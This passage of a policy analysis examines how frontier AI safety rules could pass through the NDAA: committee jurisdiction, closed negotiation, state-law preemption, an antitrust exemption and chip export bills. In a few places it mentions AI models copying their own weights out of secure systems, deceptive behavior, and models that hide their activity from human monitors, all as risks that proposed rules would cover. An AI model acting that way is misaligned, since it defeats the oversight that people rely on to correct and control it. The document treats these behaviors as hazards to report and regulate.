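Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how long Congress should wait for a better process when the risks may be urgent. But the two sides also disagree about facts:

- Supporters think a safety rule presented as a security measure will attract votes from both parties. Opponents think it could cost the defense bill votes, as the plan to block state AI laws threatened to do.
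- Supporters think the committees that know the subject can approve a rule before it goes into the NDAA. Opponents expect the defense bill to become a way around those committees.
- Supporters expect a rule to come through the closed negotiation with its obligations intact. Opponents expect leaders to add, remove or rewrite provisions when it is too late for anyone else to respond.
- Supporters think a rule in a defense bill can cover the main dangers of frontier AI, including loss of control. Some critics think the security framing will narrow it.
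- Supporters doubt that a stand-alone law will pass soon. Opponents who want a civilian regulator think Congress can still enact one, and that it is worth waiting for.

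## Whether committee boundaries keep commercial AI rules out

A legal duty on every frontier developer is a matter for the commerce committees, but the armed services committees write the defense bill. Opponents can therefore object that such a duty is in the wrong bill. Whether the objection succeeds depends on which procedural rule or custom they rely on, because Congress can set aside most of its own limits on which provisions a bill may carry.

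| Rule or custom | What it limits | How strong it is | How to get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Rule X | Which committee handles a bill | Binding on referral, but no bar to adding the same text to another bill | Offer the text as an amendment |
| House Rule XVI, clause 7 | Amendments on a different subject | Waivable objection | A House majority votes to waive it in advance |
| The House Rules Committee's choice of amendments | What members may offer on the floor | Close to an absolute bar for that debate | Win over House leaders, or try the Senate or the final negotiation |
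| Senate Rule XXII | Off-subject amendments after a vote to end debate | Waivable objection | Add the text before that vote, or get every senator's consent |
| House Rule XXII, clause 9, and Senate Rule XXVIII | New matter in a conference report | Waivable objection | A House majority and 60 senators waive it, or leaders skip the conference |
| Four corners | Outside matter that senior members of the relevant committees oppose | Custom | Leaders go ahead anyway, if they have the votes |

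### Jurisdiction and germaneness in the House

In the *Rules of the House of Representatives of the United States* (Budget Counsel, 2019), Rule X lists the subjects assigned to each committee, and Rule XII governs the referral of bills. Armed Services has "common defense generally", Energy and Commerce has "interstate and foreign commerce generally", Foreign Affairs has export controls, and Judiciary has antitrust. The Science Committee oversees the standards agency that houses CAISI. When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker, advised by the House parliamentarian, refers it to the committees whose subjects it covers.

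Rule X determines which committee a bill starts in, but it does not stop a member from proposing the text of a bill stuck in one committee as an amendment to a bill from another. The obstacle is the germaneness rule, which requires an amendment to concern the subject of the bill it would change. The House has had such a rule since 1789 and changed it in 1822, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice*. Clause 7 of Rule XVI now excludes any amendment on a "subject different from that under consideration".

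A guide from the House Rules Committee Republicans (2009) describes some of the tests for germaneness. An amendment must share the bill's fundamental purpose. For example, if a bill would build a road from city A to city B, a member cannot amend it to send the road to city C. The amendment must also fall within the jurisdiction, as set by Rule X, of the committees that received the bill. A duty on all AI developers would probably fail the jurisdiction test if a member offered it to a bill that only Armed Services had handled. If any part of an amendment fails, the whole amendment fails.

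The germaneness test becomes easier to pass once a bill contains outside matter, because later amendments on that matter can be germane even if they would not have been before. A defense bill that already has a section on commercial AI is therefore more open to further AI amendments than one without.

The germaneness rule also depends on a member enforcing it by raising a point of order, a formal claim that a proposal breaks the rules. The House can vote in advance to disallow such claims, and it did so for the FY2027 NDAA. The terms of debate, published by the House Rules Committee, waived all points of order against taking up the bill, against its provisions and against every amendment the committee had selected. The committee had also recommended a waiver a year earlier, according to its *House Report 119-255*. If the committee had selected an amendment regulating every frontier developer,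 no one could have used the germaneness rule to stop it.

### The Rules Committee as gatekeeper

The waiver helps only the amendments that the Rules Committee selects. For major bills, members can usually offer a floor amendment only if the terms of debate permit it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule* (2026). The Speaker chooses the committee's majority-party members, so its selections normally reflect what House leaders want.

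The committee blocked hundreds of the amendments filed to the FY2027 bill, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. The committee allowed 312, roughly a quarter of the total, judging by amendment numbers that run past 1,300.

Two of the first 185 amendments listed in *H.R. 8800* (House Rules Committee Democrats, 2026) deal mainly with AI and were "made in order", meaning that members could offer them. One, from Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, would require the defense secretary to produce voluntary security guidance for the Pentagon's AI contractors. The other, from Representative Vern Buchanan, a Florida Republican, would require the secretary to produce a report on AI-powered attacks and scams against military installations and personnel.

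Buchanan also proposed that the defense secretary work with the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency on a program to defend critical civilian infrastructure against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The committee did not allow this amendment, though the one that stayed within the military got through. That fits the theory that committee boundaries matter. But cost could also explain the difference, since a program costs more than a report, and the list doesn't include reasons for the committee's decisions.

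The committee's treatment of export controls is harder to explain by jurisdiction. It turned down at least six amendments on export controls or on exports of AI technology, including some with strong support from the committee that oversees the subject:

- Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs Foreign Affairs, proposed that the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of certain chips.
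- Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed extending export-control law to remote access, which lets a foreign customer use restricted chips over the internet without importing them. Foreign Affairs had approved the same text 51-0, and the House had passed it 369-22.
- Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, proposed pressing allied countries to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools. His text was nearly identical to a bill that Foreign Affairs had approved.

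The committee of jurisdiction had completed its work on the proposals in the last two cases, and its chairman sponsored the one in the first. Leaders may have disliked the proposals or preferred to settle chip policy in the final negotiation, but either way, the committee's support was not enough to get a vote.

The Rules Committee allowed amendments on subjects far from the Armed Services Committee's usual business. One, from Representative Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, would override some state and local recycling laws for defense equipment and scrap metal. Another, from Representative Wesley Hunt, a Texas Republican, sought to keep a California oil pipeline running because it supplies refineries that serve military bases. Both sponsors justified including a civilian subject by pointing to its military use, much as supporters of frontier AI rules do.

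House leaders went furthest beyond committee boundaries with the voter-identification bill. Election law is no closer to Armed Services' jurisdiction than AI development is. Under the terms of debate, the House clerk had to add the election bill "as new matter at the end" of the NDAA while preparing the official copy for the Senate. Members attached the bill by approving those terms and then passing the NDAA, without voting on it as an amendment.

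This method still requires a majority. *Fourteen Republicans paralyze House floor over SAVE America Act concerns* (Green, 2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson proposed merging the two bills to end a revolt in his own party. The House rejected the terms on June 30, then approved a second version 214-211 on July 21. Two switched votes would have defeated that version too. The majority party had to supply nearly all the votes because the usually bipartisan bill had lost Democratic support over its cost and the Iran war, as Bullis (2026) reported in *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*.

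### Looser limits in the Senate and the final negotiation

Senators can usually propose an amendment on any subject until the Senate invokes cloture, the vote of 60 senators that limits further debate. After that, Rule XXII requires amendments to be germane to the bill. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks could therefore file their antitrust exemption as an amendment to the defense bill, even though the Judiciary Committee handles antitrust.

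The timing of an AI provision matters more than its subject, because the germaneness limit that applies after cloture does not remove a provision the Senate has already adopted in a manager's amendment. The harder problem is getting the package adopted, since senators usually agree to such packages by unanimous consent and one determined opponent can hold up the package until its managers remove a provision. A Commerce Committee senator who resents losing control of AI policy can do this without citing any jurisdictional rule.

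Formal limits apply again if the two chambers set up a conference committee. House Rule XXII and Senate Rule XXVIII restrict negotiators to the matters the chambers sent them, so members can challenge a provision found in neither bill. The House can waive its rule by a simple majority, while the Senate needs 60 votes. If the Senate does not waive its rule, a successful objection removes the provision, and the House must vote again on what remains.

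These limits apply only to conference reports, and Congress now usually passes the NDAA without one. So an opponent could not have used them against any provision of the informally negotiated FY2026 act, which became law as S. 1071, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

The 2025 measure to block state AI laws was in neither chamber's bill, as MacKenzie pointed out. In a formal conference, its opponents could have raised a procedural objection on that basis. The negotiation was informal, so they had to defeat the measure politically, which they did.

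### How drafting changes the referral

A sponsor who wants to avoid a fight over jurisdiction can word the bill so that it goes to Armed Services from the start. The referrals of recent AI bills show that wording strongly affects which committee receives a bill.

| Bill | Who acts for the government | Who is covered | Where it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Mainly the Commerce Department | Developers above a computing threshold | House Energy and Commerce, and House Science |
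| Antitrust exemption (S. 5105) | Antitrust enforcers, whose powers it would limit | AI developers that share information on risks | Senate Judiciary |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) | Defense Department | The department, and contractors that supply it with frontier models | Senate Armed Services |
| Banks–Gillibrand contractor bill | Defense Department | Companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more | Unconfirmed, but probably Senate Armed Services |

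The FRONTIER Act, the broad civilian bill, would require audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It covers any developer that uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, as the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* explains, whether or not the developer has a government contract. Its official title, given in PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925* (2026), describes federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", which is almost the wording Rule X uses for the Energy and Commerce Committee. That committee and the Science Committee are each to consider the provisions within their own jurisdiction.

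A security argument for a bill does not by itself change which committee receives it. The antitrust exemption bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105* (2026). Its sponsors present it as a defense against China, but the text changes how antitrust law applies to companies. The bill's stated purpose, as given in AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), mentions antitrust and frontier-model risks but not national defense.

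Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in June, and the Senate sent it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill's stated subject is the Defense Department's use of AI, and it defines a covered contractor as an entity that develops or provides a frontier model to the department. Contractors would have to report security incidents within 72 hours and dangerous model behavior within seven days of finding it to be material, according to Gillibrand's office.

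That bill covers a wide range of dangerous incidents, including a model trying to copy its own weights out of a secure system, deceptive behavior, unauthorized autonomous action and automated research toward more powerful AI. A bill can therefore deal with loss of control and still go to a defense committee. However, this bill covers a much narrower range of companies, as any purchase condition does.

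The Banks–Gillibrand bill from October is built the same way. Vincent reported that the defense secretary would write the reporting rules to protect the department's systems, missions, personnel, operations and supply chains. That wording ties each duty to the department's own security. A bill that imposed the same reporting duties on all developers, on public safety grounds, would look much more like the FRONTIER Act.

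Replacing "Secretary of Commerce" with "Secretary of Defense" in a bill would probably not be enough to avoid the commerce committees. In the House, Energy and Commerce would still have a claim to a bill that regulated all AI developers, whichever department enforced it. The Senate usually sends a bill to the committee responsible for its main subject, so a sponsor there has a somewhat better chance of having it sent only to a friendly committee. In both chambers, it would be safer to write the rules as conditions on what the government buys.

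Jackson's House amendment covers only defense contractors and places very weak obligations on them. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as posted by the House Rules Committee, directs the defense secretary to issue security guidance within 180 days for companies that develop, maintain or operate AI for the department. The guidance must address access controls, staff vetting and monitoring, but contractors do not have to adopt any of it. Committee jurisdiction may explain why the amendment covers only contractors, but not why the guidance is voluntary, since Armed Services can write binding terms for the Pentagon's suppliers.

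When a stand-alone bill is referred to Armed Services, the committee can move ideas from it into its own NDAA text without another committee's permission. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* compares the military AI rules in the committee's FY2027 draft with Gillibrand's bill. The draft would set up a repository of data on AI failures and near misses and ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but it leaves out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act also went to Armed Services, in March, according to WTFVote's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026).

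### The four corners and the power to say no

The most effective barrier to outside provisions in the NDAA is the custom that negotiators add them only "when the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree to it". House Armed Services chairman Mike Rogers described it that way in November 2025 when he opposed the plan to block state AI laws, the Washington Examiner reported in *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*.

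The "four corners" are the chair and senior minority member of the relevant committee in each chamber. For a rule covering all frontier developers, these would normally be the leaders of House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce. An antitrust exemption would also involve the leaders of the two Judiciary committees, so a provision that touches several subjects can need agreement from more than four people.

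When a House committee agrees to let a provision in its jurisdiction into the defense bill, its chair usually writes to the chair of Armed Services. The letter waives the committee's right to consider the provision so that the bill can move faster, but it preserves the committee's claim to the subject and often requests seats in any conference with the Senate. The Armed Services chair writes back to accept those terms, and the letters normally appear in the committee report or the Congressional Record. This exchange avoids setting a precedent that Armed Services could use to claim the subject later.

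Before signing, the other committee can ask for changes, which can be minor. Representative Randy Fine, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to promote exports of American AI systems to allies. According to the House Rules Committee Democrats' list, it matched an existing bill except that it added Energy and Commerce, at that committee's request, as a recipient of the required report. The Rules Committee still did not allow the amendment. Negotiations can also be much more substantial, as in 2018, when the committees responsible for export controls and investment helped write the laws on those subjects.

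The 2025 fight over state AI laws is the most prominent example of the custom, but an imperfect test of it. The president, House Republican leaders and Senator Ted Cruz all wanted the measure. Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs Senate Commerce, had tried to put a similar ban into a tax bill earlier that year. Rogers said he would oppose the measure because the four corners did not agree. By his account, support from one corner and the White House could not make up for opposition from the others.

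The measure might have failed even if no one had mentioned jurisdiction. The Senate had voted 99-1 to remove Cruz's earlier version, and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on Senate Armed Services, called the new proposal a giveaway to large technology companies that weakened states' rights. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise then said that leaders were looking for "other places" to pass it (Werner, 2025, *Scalise Says GOP Searching for New Path to Advance AI Preemption*).

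A dispute over Syria in the same negotiation is better evidence that a single committee chair can matter. The Washington Examiner described the repeal of sanctions on Syria as a possible obstacle to the bill until Mast, whose Foreign Affairs Committee was responsible for the subject, dropped his objections. That resolved the issue without a vote by the full House to overrule him, although no written rule had given him the power to hold up the provision.

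Jurisdiction seems to be mainly a tool for people who already have some power over the bill, which would explain all of these cases. House leaders can waive the germaneness rule, write the terms of debate and avoid a formal conference. Committee boundaries will not stop them if they agree on a provision and have the votes, as happened with the voter-identification bill in the House. But when leaders are divided or unenthusiastic, a committee chair or senior minority member can use the custom to keep a provision out.

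Supporters of a duty on frontier developers are in the weaker position. Speaker Johnson has warned against smothering innovation, so he has little reason to overrule the House Energy and Commerce Committee for them, and a jurisdictional objection would let him refuse without arguing about AI safety. The committee boundary in effect blocks their proposal, although the leaders of the commerce committees could agree to let it through. Supporters could instead limit the rule to Pentagon contractors. The armed services leaders could then approve it themselves, but the rule would lose most of its reach over private companies.

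The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the model for the AI antitrust exemption, may soon provide another test of committee boundaries. Banks, utilities and other industries want to use the FY2027 NDAA to extend the act's liability protections through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The protections now depend on a temporary extension that ends on December 11. In 2025, Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee responsible for the law, Senate Homeland Security, objected to renewing it. If negotiators include the renewal despite his opposition, sponsors of AI rules will have a recent example of leaders overriding one of the four corners.

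## What survives closed negotiation

Committee leaders usually keep outside provisions out of the defense bill in private, during the weeks when House and Senate negotiators settle the final text. Since late 2025, three AI measures have depended on those talks: a block on state AI laws, an antitrust exemption for AI developers, and a set of limits on chip exports to China. Technology companies had a commercial stake in all three. They lost on the state-law block, and by early December 2026 the chipmakers among them were close to losing on the export limits.

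### How the bargaining works

Committee staff do most of the negotiating. Aides to the two armed services committees compare the House and Senate texts section by section and settle what they can, such as deadlines, wording and reports that only one chamber requested. They pass harder disputes to the chairs and senior minority members, who also consult the leaders of any other committee whose subject a provision touches. The most political questions reach the Speaker and the Senate majority leader. The negotiators then publish one text with an explanatory statement, and each chamber votes on the text as a whole.

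Outsiders do not see the offers negotiators exchange. When the House or Senate votes on an amendment, the record shows who supported it, but negotiators can drop a section without any member voting to delete it. The explanatory statement may include only a note that the agreement omits the section.

Closed negotiation favors people who care about a single provision. An aide may have dozens of disputes to settle in a week, while a chipmaker's lobbyist may have only one. The lobbyist still needs contacts to learn that the provision is under discussion and to reach the right office before negotiators finish the text. A hospital or university laboratory affected by the same provision may not hear about it until the text comes out, when it is too late to ask for a change.

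Removing a provision is also easier than adding one. Suppose five leaders must all agree to an addition, and each is 80 percent likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Real leaders trade favors and pressure each other, so the true odds may be better, but opponents still have the advantage because they need only one leader to refuse.

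A sponsor can improve a rule's odds of surviving by getting the text into one chamber's bill early, rather than first raising it during the negotiation. Once the text is in a bill, negotiators have to decide to remove it, and its supporters will notice if they do.

### The 2025 attempt to block state AI laws

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the push for preemption in late 2025 with support from Republican congressional leaders, according to Insurance Journal. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules. Everett (2025) reported in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* that House leaders wanted to add the measure to the defense bill at President Trump's request.

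It was the second attempt that year. The Senate had voted 99-1 in July to remove an earlier version from Trump's tax bill. Microsoft and Meta had made that version their top priority, and Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser, had supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). The defense bill let supporters try again without a separate Senate vote on the proposal.

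The companies argued that state rules slow progress and help Chinese competitors. Semafor quoted a related argument that small firms would face "50 different interpretations of AI governance" and could not afford to comply with all of them. Opponents said the measure would remove protections without replacing them. The version Sacks supported would have halted state efforts to hold companies accountable for harm from their AI products. Other versions would have replaced the state rules with a narrow set of federal standards.

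The existence of several versions was itself a problem. Supporters were still working out what the measure should say in the last days of the negotiation. On December 2, 2025, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the White House was working with members of both chambers on a compromise that would preserve states' rights. "Both sides are kind of dug in," he added. Mike Rogers, the House Armed Services chairman, planned to release the final bill two days later. A committee leader asked to approve the measure that week would have had no settled text and almost no time for review.

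Most Democrats and some Republicans opposed preemption, including members of the defense committees in both chambers. Everett reported on December 1 that congressional leaders would not let the dispute sink the defense bill. Preemption's backers therefore had little leverage, because if they insisted, they would lose the bill they needed. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded the next day.

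Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) credited public pressure for the measure's removal, though it had reason to credit a campaign it helped run. Its president, Brad Carson, said the industry had "activated a movement that clapped back", according to MacKenzie in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. Congress had received letters from faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers, as well as the one from state lawmakers. The committees' resistance might have been enough by itself, but members probably found it easier to refuse the White House when lawmakers from their own states were asking them to.

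The White House could still pursue its goal without Congress. Everett reported that Trump might act by executive order if negotiators rejected the measure, and Trump signed an order against state AI laws later that month. An order cannot do everything a statute can, but few others who lose in an NDAA negotiation have that option.

Semafor noted that negotiators also dropped a measure from the bill that would have restricted sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries. Nvidia had opposed this proposal, which would have put American buyers first. The proposal had started from a much stronger position than preemption because the Senate had already passed it.

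Other security measures did survive the negotiations. Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, celebrated three of them in the committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025). One was the FIGHT China Act, which limits American investment in Chinese technology. Another extended the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industrial production for national defense. So the negotiators were willing to restrict private business that year when the right committee chair wanted them to.

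### The Schiff–Banks antitrust exemption

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed their amendment, SA 6561, on July 13, 2026. It would let AI companies cooperate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise punish, but it would not require them to do anything. Competitors that agree to hold back a product normally run a serious risk of being sued, because an agreement to restrict supply can raise prices and protect the companies that make it.

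The text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), contains two exemptions. Both cover only listed security risks, such as help with building weapons and loss of control over a model.

| | Sharing information or help | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may do together | Exchange information, software, hardware, data or staff to deal with a risk | Coordinate a delay or limit on developing, training, testing, releasing or using AI |
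| Notice to the Attorney General | None | In writing and in advance, naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction |
| Explicit exclusion of price-fixing, market division and boycotts | Yes | No |
| Who must prove that the exemption applies | The companies | The companies |

Suppose two developers find that a new training method makes their models much better at hiding what they are doing from human monitors. Under the first exemption, their engineers could compare test results and share tools for detecting the behavior without having to tell the government. A company that received this information could use it only for security and would need reasonable internal controls to keep it from, say, the team that sets prices.

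If the developers also wanted to stop using the method for six months, they would need the second exemption. They would first have to send the Attorney General a written notice describing the danger and the planned pause. The amendment sets no waiting period and does not require the Attorney General's approval, so they could begin the pause as soon as they sent the notice.

The amendment would exempt the notice from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act and give officials no discretion to release it, so the public might never hear about the arrangement. The Attorney General could use the notice only to decide whether to sue to stop the arrangement. Secrecy protects details that a hostile government could exploit, but it could also keep customers and smaller competitors from knowing that the largest developers had agreed to hold something back.

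A company that relied on either exemption would be taking a legal risk. The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company that has been sued must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it applies. The developers in the example would have to show that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The amendment defines "exclusive" loosely enough to allow an insubstantial amount of other business, but an email in which an executive said the pause would give the company time to catch up with a third developer could seriously weaken the defense at trial.

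The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction after determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive. Under another clause, the amendment creates no immunity once the Attorney General has made such a determination. Read literally, that would let the Attorney General withdraw the protection, including in private lawsuits, before a court had examined the facts. Companies would therefore need to trust both the current Attorney General and future ones.

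There is a plausible reason for the table's third row, though it may look like an oversight. A joint decision to stop using a technology could resemble a boycott, so an explicit ban on boycotts might have canceled the second exemption. The clause on injunctions contains a more obvious drafting mistake. It refers to companies "described in section 3", but the amendment is a single section with no section 3 of its own. The phrase was probably left over from a version written as a separate bill. A court could likely work out what it meant, but a committee reviewing the text line by line would have had a good chance of catching the mistake first.

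Only part of what happened to the amendment next is public. The Congressional Record lists it as "ordered to lie on the table", which in the Senate means a senator can call it up later. Judging by the amendment numbers, it was one of about 100 that senators submitted that day. Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill on July 14, so the Senate never voted on the amendment.

Gold nevertheless reported in September that senators "had secured" the exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. Most likely, the bill's managers had agreed to include it in their package of uncontested amendments, which then stalled along with the bill. If so, the sponsors had done the hard part by winning over the managers without a public fight, but a dispute over the war in Iran then held up their amendment. That left them with the separate bill they introduced later in July.

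The delay may have made the exemption harder to pass. In July few people were paying attention to it. By the fall, AI companies were asking both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration had dismissed the request as an attempt by large firms to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Schiff–Banks text has more safeguards than a general exemption would, but it also permits a coordinated slowdown. Negotiators could still add it to the final bill, but they would now be doing so knowing that the administration objects to the basic idea.

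### The chip bills return

Two days after Schiff and Banks filed their amendment, a news report said that the same managers' package would include three bills on chips. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks reposted the report, which described what each would do:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role in decisions about exporting AI chips to China and other "countries of concern", and would ban sales of the most advanced chips to them for a fixed period.
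- The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.
- The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their AI chips abroad, to make smuggling harder.

Bargaining had already weakened the first bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. The version in the package banned sales for 18 months, down from two years. A provision can survive negotiation and still lose some of its force, and a reader who checked only whether the Act was in the text would miss the change. The ban would cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips and others as powerful. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which the US government allows into China case by case.

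The bills faced significant opposition from the technology industry, although companies differed over which of the three they minded most. In *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, Mills (2026) reported in September that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had promoted the bills with Banks, warned publicly that Nvidia's profits could override national security.

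The companies had reason to expect a sympathetic hearing. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that the government had already curtailed remote access (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Trump had also vouched for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Nash, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, 2026).

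But the chipmakers' case was harder to make than it had been a year earlier. Nash also reported that federal investigators were looking into whether companies had unlawfully rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms. Documents showed that the administration had approved very large sales to Chinese companies. Lawmakers in both parties responded by asking for tighter limits.

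In August, three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Scalise to demand action on the "urgently needed bills" (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). The bills still lacked the two House leaders' agreement. In July, the House Rules Committee had refused floor votes on several export-control amendments, including one with much the same aim as the MATCH Act.

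Scott, whose Banking Committee handles export controls in the Senate, was the last holdout. On December 3 he signaled support for the bills for the first time, according to Politico reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and needed only Scott's approval.

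If that agreement holds, measures that House leaders blocked from a floor vote will have survived because the same leaders accepted them in closed negotiation. This complicates the usual complaint that secret bargaining lets companies quietly remove rules they dislike. Nobody outside the talks can say what the leaders received in exchange, if anything.

### What the outcomes suggest about industry power

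Adding the chip measure that failed in 2025 gives four cases to compare.

| Measure | Who wanted it | Who opposed it | When it entered | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on state AI laws | White House, House Republican leaders, Meta, OpenAI, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | Most Democrats, some Republicans, defense committee members, state lawmakers | November 2025, during the final negotiation | Left out |
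| Priority for American chip buyers | Supporters in both parties | Nvidia | 2025, in the Senate's bill | Dropped in the negotiation |
| Antitrust exemption | Schiff and Banks, with Google among the endorsers | The Trump administration, which criticized a broader request | July 2026, as a Senate amendment | No Senate vote, and undecided in early December |
| Three chip bills | Banks, Warren, conservative groups | Nvidia and AMD | July 2026, in the Senate managers' package | Leaders agreed to include them, but had not released the text |

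Two outcomes from 2025 are consistent with a closed process that favors whoever wants to keep a provision out. Some of the richest companies in the world could not add a provision, even with the support of the president and the House leadership. Nvidia, which wanted Congress to leave the law as it was, succeeded.

The 2026 chip bills would be an exception, but they had several advantages that preemption lacked. Their texts were public for months, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three. They had sponsors in both parties and were in the Senate managers' package by July. They also benefited from the smuggling investigations, which no sponsor could have planned. With so few cases, it is impossible to tell which advantage mattered most.

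The industry was also divided in these disputes. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic quit the Information Technology Industry Council, a major trade association, over chip policy in September. Anthropic has long supported chip export controls and has a commercial reason to, since limits on chip sales hurt Nvidia but also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Google and OpenAI wanted preemption, a fight that wasn't about chip exports.

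Lobbying records give limited information about these fights. Federal law requires companies and lobbying firms to file quarterly reports that list the bills and issues they worked on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and roughly how much they spent in total. They do not have to disclose which side they took, which members they met, or how much they spent on a particular provision. A filing that listed "National Defense Authorization Act, provisions related to AI" could come from a company that supported or opposed including the chip bills in the final text.

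That limits what POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* can show. It found a jump in spending in the third quarter of 2026, which is consistent with lobbying on the exemption and the chip bills, since both surfaced in July. But the companies were also facing stand-alone AI bills and bipartisan criticism in those months, and their spending totals cover lobbying on all of these issues. For now, the best evidence about who lobbied for what comes from journalists and the companies' own statements.

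There is better evidence that companies have access to congressional staff. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin on an industry-funded trip to meet executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. The aides included staff for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force and for an important AI subcommittee. The companies were lobbying Congress to preempt state AI rules. Some of the aides were working on a federal AI bill, so companies also have this kind of access to the people who write stand-alone bills. With a stand-alone bill, however, other groups can read a published draft and respond to it before a committee votes.

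Companies can also pressure lawmakers through elections. Semafor noted that Leading the Future, a political group that supports the AI industry, launched in 2025 with $100 million. Preemption still failed in December. The money may have affected how members thought about other AI votes, but there is no good way to measure this.

A legal duty on frontier developers would be an addition to the bill, so developers that opposed it would need to persuade only one or two of the leaders whose agreement it required. They would also be defending their own interests, whereas in the chip dispute the costs fell mainly on chipmakers, and at least one leading AI developer wanted the restrictions. Supporters of a safety rule could still follow the chip bills' sponsors by publishing the text early, getting the responsible committee to approve it, and having it in one chamber's bill by summer. The 2025 proposal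 on chip buyers shows that even this may take a second year.

### The FY2027 bill in early December 2026

The FY2027 NDAA was not yet law on December 5, 2026. The House had passed its version in July, the Senate had not passed one, and leaders were finishing a negotiated text. Bloomberg had reported that they could release it as early as that week, according to Faisal. Until its release, the only evidence that the text would include the chip bills was a reported agreement, and it was unknown whether the exemption would survive.

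Two disputes from the summer could still cause trouble. The first is the voter-identification bill that the House attached to its version. Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass it, while Trump said he would sign no other legislation until it reached his desk, as Lee reported in July. The negotiators can leave it out, but they would then rely on Trump to drop his threat. The second is the war in Iran. Democrats blocked the Senate's bill over it, and the final text will probably need some of their votes to reach 60.

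A year earlier, the president signed the bill 11 days after the final text was released. At a similar pace, the FY2027 bill would become law before Christmas, with some time left before Congress's term ends in early January. A longer delay would make a veto more dangerous. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or return a bill. If the term ends before those days run out, Trump could kill the bill by leaving it unsigned, and Congress could not override him.

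## Why most AI provisions in defense bills are studies, briefings and pilot programs

Most of the AI provisions that survive the closed negotiation are instructions to the government. The FY2026 act had nearly three times as many AI measures as the previous year's, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), but few of them require private companies to do anything. Some advocates still value these provisions because they think a modest provision prepares the way for a stronger law.

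### What the FY2026 act's AI sections do

The table below sorts 19 of the act's AI sections by what they require. Fourteen are the sections with AI content in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The other five come from summaries by CSET and Basumallik and colleagues. Each section counts once, under the strongest obligation it creates, so a section that orders both a policy and a report counts as a policy. The rows run from the weakest obligation to the strongest.

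| Type | Sections | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Report or notice to Congress | 1061, 1542 | 2 |
| New committee, institute or pilot program | 224, 914, 1534, 1535, 5301 | 5 |
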